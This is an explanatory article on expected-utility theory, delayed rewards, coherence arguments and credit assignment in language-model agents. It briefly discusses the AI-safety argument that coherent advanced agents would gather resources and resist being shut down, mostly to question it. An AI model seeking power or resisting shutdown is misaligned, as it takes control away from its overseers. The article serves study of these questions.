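# Whether AI agents reason by expected utility when rewards are uncertain and delayed

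## Expected utility, delayed reward and how an AI agent works

Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose between actions when their results are uncertain. A decision-maker who follows it assigns a probability and a numerical value to each possible outcome of each action, averages the values weighted by their probabilities, and takes the action with the highest average. It is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality (choosing good means to whatever ends one has), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022). According to the companion entry, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility*, the theory makes faulty predictions about many real-life choices, though this leaves open whether people ought to choose that way.

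An AI agent here means a learned system that observes, acts and observes again in a loop. It is usually a language model with tools and a memory. People give such agents long tasks, in which the reward for a good early decision is uncertain and comes late. Whether agents weigh such rewards by expected utility affects how well people can predict their behaviour. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) bases a mathematical argument about power-seeking on the premise that the agent maximises expected utility, and calls this "undeniably a substantive assumption".

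### One choice and three ways to reverse it

Suppose an agent can take $100 now, or give it up for a 0.7 chance of $250 in ten weeks and a 0.3 chance of nothing. The expected utility of an action A is

EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P(o | A) is the probability of an outcome if the agent does A, and U is the utility function, the numbers that measure how much the agent values each outcome. A set of consistency conditions on preferences, the axioms, stands behind this formula. If every dollar is worth the same to the agent, utility is simply the amount of money, and the gamble comes to 0.7 × 250 + 0.3 × 0 = 175.

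That figure doesn't account for the delay, because the formula combines probabilities and utilities but has no separate term for time. The usual solution is to add a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.95 per week, a reward ten weeks away counts for 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.599, of its face value. Waiting is then worth 175 × 0.599, or about $104.80, so the agent waits.

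A constant factor per week is only one way to weigh delay. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general form, in which an option's value is its reward times a weight that depends on the delay. Researchers usually fit people's choices with a hyperbolic weight, which drops quickly at first and then more slowly. Which form fits language models is an open question.

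The agent chooses to wait because waiting is worth more than the alternative, but the difference is less than five dollars, so changing any one part of the calculation can reverse the choice. If the agent puts the chance of payment at 0.6, waiting is worth $89.8. If it keeps the chance at 0.7 but discounts by a factor of 0.9 a week, waiting is worth $61.0.

The remaining change concerns the utility of money. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that each further dollar is worth less to someone who already has many, which is why paying 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000 can be sensible for a rich man but not for a pauper. Under a square-root utility function, which has this property, $100 has a utility of 10 and $250 has a utility of only 15.8. The delayed gamble then comes to 0.7 × 15.8 × 0.599, or 6.6, which is less than 10, so the agent takes the $100 now. Even if utility is linear in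 money, a small change in one of the other numbers is enough to make the agent take the $100, either a probability below about 0.67 or a discount factor below about 0.946.

An agent's ranking of outcomes therefore cannot settle its choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a walker who thinks rain has a probability of 0.6. If getting wet has utility 0, carrying an umbrella 5 and walking dry without one 10, taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, leaving it at home has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4, although the ranking is the same.

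A single choice is hard to interpret because an agent that takes the $100 may be doubtful about getting the later reward, impatient or averse to risk. Two further offers, one without the risk and one without the delay, separate these explanations. Each figure in the table is the amount of money today that the agent values as much as the offer. If the figure is above $100, the agent turns down the $100.

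| Agent | 0.7 chance of $250 in ten weeks | $250 for certain in ten weeks | $250 today on a fair coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.7, 0.95, linear value) | $104.8 | $149.7 | $125.0 |
| Puts the chance of payment at 0.6 | $89.8 | $149.7 | $125.0 |
| Discounts at 0.9 a week | $61.0 | $87.2 | $125.0 |
| Has square-root utility | $43.9 | $89.6 | $62.5 |

The second offer alone would not have been enough, because when payments are certain, an agent with square-root utility and a discount factor of 0.95 makes the same choices as one with linear value and a factor of 0.95², about 0.90. A researcher who offered only sure payments could easily mistake one for the other. Errors can also cancel out. An agent that overestimates the chance of payment as 0.9 and discounts by a factor of 0.93 a week values the original offer at $108.9, so it waits, as the agent in the first row does, but for different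 reasons.

The same difficulty arises in research on language models. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) tries to infer a model's utilities from its decisions about clinical cases, but the same choice fits different utilities under different beliefs. The researchers therefore measure the belief separately, by giving the model the clinical evidence and asking for the probability that the patient has the condition. Other ways of asking did not change their results significantly, which suggests that the wording of the question matters little, but this cannot show that the reported probability is the one that drives the model's decision.

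### Many choices in a row

A long task is a chain of such choices, and each one changes what the agent can do next. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which consists of states (the situations the agent can be in), actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward R(s, a), a number that scores each step. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to include whatever still matters from the past. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action based on what the agent has observed.

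The sum of the rewards over an episode is the return. With a discount factor γ it is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Kevin Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, treats finding the policy with the highest expected return as a case of maximising expected utility, with rewards in place of utilities. This substitution can be misleading for a learned agent, because the reward used to score the agent may differ from what it values.

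According to Murphy, the discount factor keeps the return finite when a task has no end, and it favours earlier rewards. At 0.99 a step, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. With a factor of zero, the agent cares only about the immediate reward. A factor of γ can also represent a probability of 1 − γ that the interaction ends at the next step, rather than impatience. In that case, 0.95 a week suits an agent with a horizon of roughly twenty weeks, and 0.9 suits one with a horizon of roughly ten. The agent in the third row of the table might then be perfectly patient but doubt that the arrangement will last until payday. If it were certain that the arrangement would last, it could use a factor of 1, and the offer would be worth the full $175.

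Now add a second decision to the example. In week five the agent learns for certain whether the $250 will come, and at that point it can still take the $100 instead. To value waiting today, it has to know what it would do in week five. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, expresses this dependence:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The value of a state is the reward for the best action plus the discounted average value of the states that action may lead to, assuming the agent keeps choosing the best action. These values are calculated backwards from the end. After good news in week five, the $250 is still five weeks away and is worth $193.4, so the agent keeps waiting. After bad news, it takes the $100. The average value in week five is therefore 0.7 × 193.4 + 0.3 × 100 = $165.4, which is worth $128.0 today.

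The option to change course adds $23 to the value of waiting. For the agent that puts the chance of payment at 0.6, it raises that value from $89.8 to $120.8, so that agent should now wait. If the agent fails to think ahead to week five, it will still value waiting at $89.8 and take the cash, even though its beliefs, patience and tastes are the same. Working out what would follow from an action before taking it is called lookahead, and an agent can lack it even when nothing else is wrong.

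Solving the equation exactly requires a list of states and a known probability for every transition. This is possible for small board games and textbook problems, but in other problems the number of possible futures quickly becomes too large to handle. With ten possible actions at each step and three possible results of each, there are about 590 trillion different ten-step futures. The transition probabilities are also usually unknown, so the agent has to learn from experience.

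Often the state itself is hidden, and the agent sees only evidence about it. It then needs a probability for each possible state, which it should revise by Bayes' rule:

P(state | evidence) = P(evidence | state) × P(state) / P(evidence)

Suppose an agent gives a 0.7 probability that the other party will pay, and the other party then replies late to a message. If reliable payers reply late with probability 0.2 and defaulters with probability 0.6, the probability of payment falls to 0.14 / 0.32, or about 0.44. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* calls it "wildly intractable" to keep such beliefs exactly and find the best policy for them, so any real agent, however good, has to approximate when part of its world is hidden.

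### What a current agent consists of

The model at the centre of an agent is first trained to predict text. The K2 Team (2026) documents in *K2-Horizon* how it built one family of open models. The largest learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature. It then trained on about 1.9 trillion further tokens, which were more carefully selected and included records of agents at work.

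The team then used reinforcement learning, in which a model acts, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. They trained a separate version for each of five domains, including search and tool use. Each version acted in an environment, such as a search engine or a simulated user, and a verifier scored the outcome. Finally, the team merged the five versions into one model and trained it on demonstrations.

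Commercial developers publish less. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one 2026 model, describes training on internet text, public and private datasets and synthetic data, then post-training towards the values in a document called Claude's constitution. Neither account mentions developers writing a utility function into the model.

The trained model only turns text into more text. The harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated turns, makes it an agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in OpenAI's programming agent. The harness assembles a prompt from instructions, descriptions of the tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as running a command. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends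 the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model produces a final message. One user request can involve hundreds of tool calls.

The model's input therefore has to include everything the agent has observed so far, and that input has a maximum length, called the context window. When the record grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system that keeps the full log outside the window, because it is hard to know in advance which details later steps will need.

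Anthropic's engineers also found that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, finished tasks prematurely as it neared the limit of its context window. They changed the harness to compensate, but later found that Claude Opus 4.5 no longer behaved this way. Anyone who saw only the early finishes might have attributed them to a steep discount factor.

In theory, this fits the mathematics of the previous section quite well. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) models a language-model agent as a Markov decision process with hidden states, where tool results are the observations and the language model is the policy. The agent receives a reward for completing the task and may receive smaller ones for progress along the way. Training aims for a high expected discounted return. The only reward can be a single score for success at the end of the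 episode, as in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026).

But this describes the training problem, and a policy can do well in training without performing the calculation that defines success. A program that solves the Bellman equation stores transition probabilities and values, then chooses the action with the largest value. A language-model agent has no such component. Its model outputs probabilities of the next token, not of payment in ten weeks. The tools that Bolin lists for Codex include a command line, a web search and a tool for updating the task plan, and none of these is for weighing outcomes. Once training is over, the agent's loop doesn't use the reward. The discount factor in training also applies per step of interaction rather than per unit of time, and an agent can let ten simulated weeks pass in one step or spend a hundred steps on an afternoon's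 work.

The basic design of an AI agent includes no explicit expected-utility calculation, but an agent can still do one. A model typically writes out some reasoning before it acts, and there it can multiply a probability of 0.7 by a reward of 250. It can also run a few lines of code to do this. Training may also have produced an equivalent calculation inside the network without anyone programming it.

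The behavioural evidence is mixed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) analysed models' decisions about contracts that paid off only if the model succeeded. Given the models' own estimates of their chances of success, the decisions approximately maximised an expected utility that rose with profit. The paper adds that models do not necessarily use their stated confidence when they decide.

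In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how agents arrive at an action. They placed agents in small grid worlds described in text and separately estimated what the agents believed about the world, how they valued the available actions, and which action they preferred as their reasoning went on. Changes in belief did not consistently explain changes in the preferred action. So an overall fit between an agent's choices and expected utility in one setting is weak evidence about how the agent reasoned.

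### Five parts of the reasoning

To handle the $250 offer by expected utility, an agent needs five things, and it can fail at any one of them alone:

1. Knowledge of consequences. The agent has to know that giving up the $100 can lead to a payment later, and what might prevent it.
2. Probabilities. It has to judge how likely the payment is, revise that judgement when a late reply comes in, and act on the revised figure.
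3. Preferences. Its choices have to reflect reasonably stable values for the outcomes, including how much better $250 is than $100 and how much risk that justifies.
4. Weighting of time. Ten weeks of delay should count for about as much in one decision as in the next, whatever the rate.
5. Lookahead. Before it turns down the cash, the agent has to take account of the choice it will face in week five.

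## What it takes to count as a rational decision-maker

An agent can have all five of these things and still decide in some other way, and an agent that lacks several can still do well. Whether an agent counts as rational depends on the standard used, and three are common.

An agent meets the as-if standard if all its choices maximize expected utility under some utility function and some set of probabilities, however it makes them. To meet the process standard, it must internally represent outcomes, probabilities and utilities, combine them and act on the result. The results standard compares what the agent achieves with the best that anyone with the same information could achieve, and researchers call the shortfall regret. In the example with a second decision in week five, waiting is worth $128, so an agent that takes the $100 has an expected regret of $28. The information has to be the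 same because an agent that waits and never gets its money may have had a good policy and bad luck.

A lookup table with three entries can handle that offer: wait today, keep waiting after good news in week five, and take the cash after bad news. It meets the as-if and results standards but fails the process standard because it contains no probabilities or utilities. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off above it also passes as an as-if maximiser, with a utility function that peaks at 20 degrees. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting a system, from the beliefs and desires it would sensibly have, the intentional stance. But the thermostat gives a poor result if someone leaves a window open in January, because it keeps the heating on and the owner pays for the wasted heat.

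An agent can also calculate expected utility and get a bad result. If it puts the chance of payment at 0.95 when the true figure is 0.2, it will turn down $100 for an offer worth about $30 (without the second decision). An agent that calculates expected utility for every decision but makes up new utilities each time may not even meet the as-if standard. A purchasing agent, by contrast, might prefer supplier A to B, B to C and C to A when their prices differ by a cent. No utility function over suppliers fits those choices, but the agent still never loses more than a cent or two on an order.

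The differences matter most when circumstances change. If the cash offer rises from $100 to $150, an agent that calculates can work out a new answer, but the lookup table will still return "wait".

### The theorems behind the as-if standard

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the as-if standard its classic form in the 1940s. Their theorem is about preferences between lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with known probabilities. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, states its four axioms, which amount to the following:

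1. Completeness. For any lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X.
2. Transitivity. If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
3. Independence. If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise to one that gives Y with probability p and Z otherwise, for any Z and any p between 0 and 1.
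4. Continuity. If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other mixture of X and Z.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives everyday examples of preferences that violate transitivity and continuity. A coffee drinker can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in both cases prefers less sugar. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three, which violates transitivity. Someone violates continuity if they prefer two candy bars to one but would not accept any chance of sudden death, however small, to get the second.

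The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function U such that the agent likes X at least as much as Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y). The utilities come from the preferences themselves. If $0 has a utility of 0 and $250 has a utility of 1, the utility of $100 is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between $100 for certain and a p chance of $250. This is 0.4 for an agent that values every dollar equally and about 0.63 for the agent with square-root utility. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, but once it is made, the preferences determine every other utility. The theorem doesn't require the agent to represent these numbers internally.

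Outside casinos, agents rarely know the exact probabilities. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive both probabilities and utilities from preferences. His theorem is about acts, which attach a consequence to each possible state of the world. If an agent would rather win a prize if the other party pays than win the same prize if a fair coin lands heads, it treats payment as having a probability above one half. Comparisons with finer events, such as particular sequences of several coin tosses, narrow that probability to a single number. If the agent's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, one probability distribution and one utility function account for all of them.

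The derivation works only if a consequence is worth the same to the agent in every state. An agent that needs money more when the other party defaults will find bets on default attractive, and an observer could mistake this need for a belief that default is likely. Savage's theory rules out utilities that vary by state, as Isaiah Andrews (2026) notes in *Revealed Rationality*.

### The argument that capable agents will be coherent

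Writers on AI safety have used these results to predict how advanced agents will behave. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* gives an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Someone who prefers being in San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco and San Jose to Oakland will waste a lot of money on taxi rides. Philosophers call a scheme that drains an agent's money in this way a money pump.

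The general argument has two premises. First, an agent that no utility function can represent is liable to follow a dominated strategy, one that leaves it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none. Second, sufficiently advanced agents will not follow dominated strategies. If both are true, such agents will behave as expected-utility maximisers, and many authors infer from this that they will gather resources and resist being shut down. One argument for the second premise is that training penalises sure losses and so eliminates them, though Tarsney mentions this argument only to express scepticism.

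Gustafsson shows that foresight protects a traveller from the simple taxi scheme but not from a revised one. Suppose the traveller is in Oakland and knows that three offers will come in turn, and that accepting one ends the sequence. The first is to pay a dollar and stay in Oakland, the second is a free ride to San Francisco, and the third is a free ride to San Jose. At the third offer the traveller would go to San Jose, which it prefers to Oakland. The second offer is therefore a choice between San Francisco and San Jose, and the traveller would choose San Francisco. That makes the first offer a choice between Oakland minus a dollar and San Francisco. If the traveller prefers Oakland by more than a dollar, it pays because it has looked ahead, although it could have stayed for free by declining all three offers.

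### Preferences with gaps

Thornley objects that no theorem establishes the first premise. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage link axioms to utility functions and don't involve losses. Dutch-book arguments do involve sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's probabilities. The complete class theorem comes closest. By this theorem, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility under some probability distribution that gives every possible circumstance a nonzero chance. But the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it can't show that agents need them.

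Completeness is the most questionable requirement. An agent that prefers neither a Fabergé egg nor a long-lost wedding album may be indifferent between them, in which case adding a dollar to the egg would make the agent prefer the egg. If the extra dollar doesn't create a preference, the agent has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. A utility function can't represent this gap, because the album would need the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg plus a dollar, even though the agent prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone.

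Such preferences are common in ordinary life, according to *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* (Bales, Cohen and Handfield, 2013). The extra-dollar test is not conclusive, however, because an indifferent agent that ignores small differences would respond the same way. *Small amendment arguments* (Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) works out the conditions under which such tests do reveal a gap in an agent's preferences.

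A trader might try to exploit the gap by offering the agent the album for the egg, and then the egg minus a dollar for the album. The agent's preferences allow both swaps, which together cost it a dollar, but they don't require either one. Thornley suggests that the agent never choose anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that has traded the egg for the album refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album. Thornley proves that the policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from later choices. Money pumps aimed at the agent's gaps then can't exploit it, even though no utility function represents its preferences.

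Gustafsson has a stronger pump, which does not depend on the agent happening to make the wrong swap. The owner of the egg gets four offers in turn, and accepting one ends the trading:

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album minus $1. (If the owner declines, it keeps the egg for free.)

Gustafsson argues that a rational agent avoids an option that may turn out worse than the alternative and can't turn out better. The owner could choose either option at the fourth offer, so declining the third could leave it with the album minus $1 and can't lead to anything it prefers to the album. It would therefore accept the album at the third offer. The second offer is then a choice between the egg minus $2 and the album, and the owner could again choose either. Declining the first offer could therefore leave it with the egg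 minus $2 and can't lead to anything it prefers to the egg minus $1, so the owner pays the dollar.

Thornley's policy also blocks this money pump, because an owner that has declined the album will not later accept the album minus $1. Gustafsson would call that refusal a mistake, based on a principle called decision-tree separability. It holds that only what can still happen bears on whether a choice is rational, so an option the agent gave up earlier is irrelevant.

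That may be right as an account of rationality, but the coherence argument is a prediction, and it requires capable agents to ignore the options they have turned down. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* also questions this assumption. A language-model agent usually has its earlier offers in its input, and training could easily make its choices depend on them. This would protect the agent from money pumps unless the harness dropped those offers when it shortened a long record. Gustafsson does not assume that money pumps are likely to arise, or try to show that coherent preferences are useful.

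The objection does not help every incoherent agent. Gustafsson's argument against cycles does not rely on completeness, and the traveller with the three cities could escape only by acting against its own preferences.

The reply most relevant to learned agents is that gaps in an agent's preferences can leave it worse off over many trades. John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, imagine two people who share a pizza and swap it for another only if both agree. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. One likes anchovy least and vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy. The other likes anchovy best and vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair can therefore be stuck with mushroom even when they could reach pepperoni by way of anchovy. If each gives up a veto with a suitable probability, they end up with anchovy as often as before, pepperoni more often and mushroom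 less often. By the same reasoning, a single agent with gaps in its preferences would gain by filling them.

In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replied that the gain depends on a shortsighted veto rule, since an agent that looks ahead can sometimes accept anchovy as a step towards pepperoni without changing its preferences. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that it is odd for shortsighted traders to sign farsighted contracts, but they point out that a designer or a training process could shape a shortsighted agent's preferences in advance. Learned agents come about in roughly this way, so training may well fill preference gaps that reduce reward, but there is no similar pressure to fill gaps that don't.

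The coherence argument therefore supports a tendency towards coherence but does not guarantee it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* describes a pressure towards coherence that may often be too weak to matter. But a commenter on Thornley's post pointed out that an agent's only violation of an axiom could be in a case that never comes up. Strictly, no utility function would represent that agent, but this would make no practical difference.

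### When every behaviour fits

The as-if standard may also be too easy to meet. If outcomes are whole histories, meaning everything that happens from start to finish, then any policy maximises expected utility under some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to every history in which the agent's actions match the policy and 0 to every other history, so following the policy has an expected utility of 1, the highest possible. For example, a passenger who circles the bay by taxi all day maximises expected utility under a function that rewards circling. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised this point in a 2018 post against inferring goal-directed behaviour from coherence.

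Gustafsson responds by limiting which outcomes can count as different. If it would be irrational to care about the difference between two outcomes, the theory should treat them as the same. Without some such limit, no sequence of choices could be irrational. But this limit requires a judgement about which preferences are reasonable, and a trained agent's preferences may not fit it.

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), also by Wentworth and Lorell, avoids that judgement by giving value only to the final state. For example, an agent in a world without chance might be able to move from any city to any other at each step, but have a policy of always staying where it is. If it starts in Oakland, it stays there although it could reach San Jose, so Oakland must be at least as good a place to finish as San Jose. If it starts in San Jose, the same reasoning means San Jose must be at least as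 good as Oakland. The policy can therefore be optimal only if all cities are equally good. If rewards along the way are also allowed, any policy can be optimal again, because each step it takes can be rewarded.

So the as-if standard rules out some behavior when the observer says in advance what the utility depends on, and it rules out the most when an agent acts now for the sake of something much later, as in long tasks. The theorem doesn't cover chance, and its proof fails when part of the state is hidden, as it usually is for an agent working through tools. A commenter on the same post asked why anyone should expect a trained system to have utilities restricted in this way. The observer can also choose the wrong restriction. An agent that runs a business and turns down a profitable lie looks incoherent to an observer who counts only the final bank balance, but the agent may care about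 honesty.

Katja Grace (2021) answers the triviality objection differently. She argues that coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs the agent actually has, so behaviour isn't coherent just because an outsider can find a utility function that fits it. This answer moves from the as-if standard towards the process standard, so anyone who relies on it needs evidence about the agent's internal workings.

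### Testing a finite set of choices

The classic theorems are about preferences between all possible options, but a tester sees only a limited number of choices. Some axioms, such as continuity, have no consequences for a finite set of options. Andrews argues that results from the economics of revealed preference, which infers what people want from what they choose, close this gap and suit language models well.

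Suppose an agent has $10 a week to spend on paper and ink. In the first week, paper costs $1 a unit and ink costs $2, and the agent buys 2 units of paper and 4 of ink. The next week the prices swap, and it buys 4 units of paper and 2 of ink. Each week it could have bought the other week's basket for $8. If more is always better, its choices imply that it strictly prefers each basket to the other, so no utility function can explain both purchases.

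The economist Sydney Afriat proved that if a set of purchases contains no loops of this kind, whether of two purchases or more, some utility function accounts for all of it. A common measure of the size of the inconsistency gives consistent purchases a score of 1. This example scores 0.8, because the contradiction disappears once a basket counts as affordable only if it costs less than 80% of the budget.

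In 2015, Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published a similar test for choices under uncertainty. The agent spends a budget on claims that each pay out in a different state of the world. It passes exactly when a single probability distribution and a single risk-averse or risk-neutral utility function explain all its purchases. An agent with coherent probabilities and coherent preferences could still fail by not combining them. As of August 2026, Andrews knew of no such test on a language model.

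Because these results have an "if and only if" form, an agent that passes the tests can't fail any other test of the same kind of rationality on the same choices. The tests only compare the agent's choices with one another, so people don't need to supply correct answers. Andrews proposes that developers use the size of the inconsistency to evaluate models and as a penalty in training.

But passing doesn't show that the agent's goals are good. An agent that spends its whole budget on printer ink every week passes, even if the office has no printer. Andrews stresses that a coherent agent's probabilities and utilities could both be terrible. Its probabilities can be consistent with each other but far from how often things happen, which only a comparison with real events would reveal. A short test is also easy to pass by luck, because many careless ways of shopping produce no contradiction in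 two or three purchases.

A failure also needs some interpretation. Andrews recommends giving a model one fixed role for each set of questions, since a cautious pensioner and a venture capitalist may choose differently. But if the model's answers change when the same problem is reworded, Andrews counts that as a violation. A model can also fail because it prefers known risks to unknown ones, which Savage's theory does not allow but some designers might want in a system that faces real uncertainty.

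### Rationality with limited computation

The standard theory ignores the effort of thinking. The economist Herbert Simon argued in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that no person or organisation can do the calculations it requires. In Simon's model, a decision-maker sets a level that is good enough, looks at options one at a time and takes the first that reaches it. Someone selling a house, for example, decides on an acceptable price instead of estimating the probability of every future bid. The level rises if good options turn out to be easy to find and falls if they are scarce. Simon later called this satisficing.

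The modern form of the idea asks for the best use of limited computation. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian defined it in 1995 as bounded optimality. Among all the programs p that a given machine M can run, the bounded-optimal one is

p* = argmaxₚ EU(p, M, E)

where EU(p, M, E) is the expected utility of running the program on that machine in the environment E. A slow program is penalised automatically, since the world moves on while it computes. Resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed to explain human thinking, instead subtracts an explicit cost of computation from the utility of the result.

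With the $250 offer, the agent that puts the chance of payment at 0.6 gets something worth $120.80 instead of $100 by thinking ahead to week five, so doing so is worthwhile if it costs less than $20.80. The agent that puts the chance at 0.7 waits whether or not it thinks ahead, so thinking ahead isn't worth even one cent to it.

Neither agent can know this before it has done the calculation, and working out whether to calculate is a further calculation. Bounded optimality avoids this regress because it applies to whole programs, and a designer or a training process can find the best program for the agent. The best program for a small machine may be the three-entry lookup table, or one that violates an axiom wherever repairing the violation would lose more than it gained, as with the purchasing agent and its three suppliers. Reasoning uses up a language-model agent's money, time and context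 window. Ordering printer paper without weighing any probabilities may therefore be the best policy available to it, and is poor evidence of how it would handle a decision worth thousands of dollars.

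## What training on delayed rewards teaches an agent

Much of the search for a good language-model agent program happens through reinforcement learning. When the only reward comes at the end of a long task, training has to determine which earlier actions contributed to it, a problem called credit assignment.

### From a late reward to an early action

The most common approach for language models is the policy gradient, which repeats four steps:

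1. Sample an episode. The agent attempts the task, drawing each action at random according to the probabilities its policy gives.
2. Compute the return.
3. Subtract a baseline, such as the average return on this task. The difference is called the advantage.
4. Adjust the network so that the actions in the episode become more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, in proportion to its size.

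*GraphHCA* (2026), which proposes a credit-assignment method for agents, gives the average adjustment as

∇J = E[ Σ Aₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here J is the expected return, π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to action aₜ in state sₜ, Aₜ is the advantage of that action, and ∇ is the direction in which to change the network's weights. The baseline matters because an agent that usually scores 95 should learn to avoid what it did when it scored 90, even though 90 is positive. The agent doesn't have to foresee the reward, because an early action becomes more likely after good results follow it.

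The other approach uses a learned value function, often called a critic. This is usually a second network, which estimates the return the agent can expect from each state. After every step, the training code compares the critic's estimates before and after:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

If the step brings no reward, δ is the change in the estimate, with the later estimate discounted, as *T2SPO* (2026) notes for agents whose reward comes at the end. A positive δ means things now look better than they did, so the last action gets credit. The critic also moves its earlier estimate towards the later one. Its estimates near the end of a task improve first, then the ones before them, so information about a late reward passes back step by step. This process is a learned approximation of the backward calculation in the Bellman equation.

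### Two hundred steps and one grade

Suppose an agent has 200 steps to move a company's customer records to a new database. An automatic check then gives a reward of 1 if the new database works and 0 if it doesn't.

Group-based methods such as GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) don't use a critic. They run the same task several times and use the group's average reward as the baseline. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so every step of a successful attempt gets an advantage of +0.75 and every step of a failed one gets −0.25. GRPO normally also divides these advantages by the group's standard deviation, which makes them +1.73 and −0.58.

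In one successful attempt, the agent makes a backup at step 12, deletes live records by mistake at step 90 and restores them from the backup at step 91. The table compares the credit from GRPO, before that division, with the credit from an accurate critic without discounting.

| Part of the attempt | Critic's estimate | Credit from the critic | Credit from the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a backup | 0.25 → 0.30 | +0.05 | +0.75 |
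| Deletes the table | 0.30 → 0.05 | −0.25 | +0.75 |
| Restores the table | 0.05 → 0.30 | +0.25 | +0.75 |
| The other 197 steps | 0.30 → 1 | +0.70 in total | +0.75 each |

The group method makes the deletion and the backup equally more likely after a successful attempt, and it makes a sensible backup less likely after a failed one.

These errors tend to cancel out over many attempts. Suppose the agent makes a backup half the time, and a backup raises the chance of passing from 0.2 to 0.3. In a large group, the backup's average credit is 0.3 − 0.25 = +0.05, the same as the critic gives. But each attempt contributes either +0.75 or −0.25, so it takes about 300 attempts, or 60,000 steps, to clearly distinguish the backup's benefit from chance.

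An agent learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, because no attempt's reward differs from the group average. If the agent gets each step of a 200-step task right with probability 0.98 and any mistake fails the task, it succeeds less than 2% of the time, and about 87% of groups of eight attempts contain no success.

More attempts don't always help, either. Zhang (2026) proves in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, that text records can be insufficient to tell whether an action helped or hurt. For example, an agent might retry a request whenever a server is overloaded, and only then, while the records omit the load and every attempt passes. The retries may have rescued the overloaded attempts, or those attempts may have been going to pass anyway and a retry would have ruined the others. The records would be the same in both cases. A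 researcher can find out by restoring the exact situation and trying both actions, but this is often impossible with a live website or a customer.

### Finer credit over long episodes

Credit assignment gets harder as agents take on longer tasks. Zhang cites a programming set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. Zhang also counts 56 credit assignment methods published between January 2024 and July 2026.

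*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that doesn't need a critic. When several attempts reach the same state, the method compares what followed each action taken from that state. It also compares whole attempts, as GRPO does. In the paper's example, an agent on a shopping site clicks the wrong product, goes back, clicks the right one and succeeds. Another attempt moves on to the next page of results and fails. With a discount factor of 0.95, the wrong click gets about 90% of the right click's return because it came two steps earlier, and the move to the next page gets nothing. The method therefore ranks the three actions sensibly. It beat GRPO by more than 12% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks with up to 50 steps, and by more than 9% on the shopping benchmark WebShop. The models were small, with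 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

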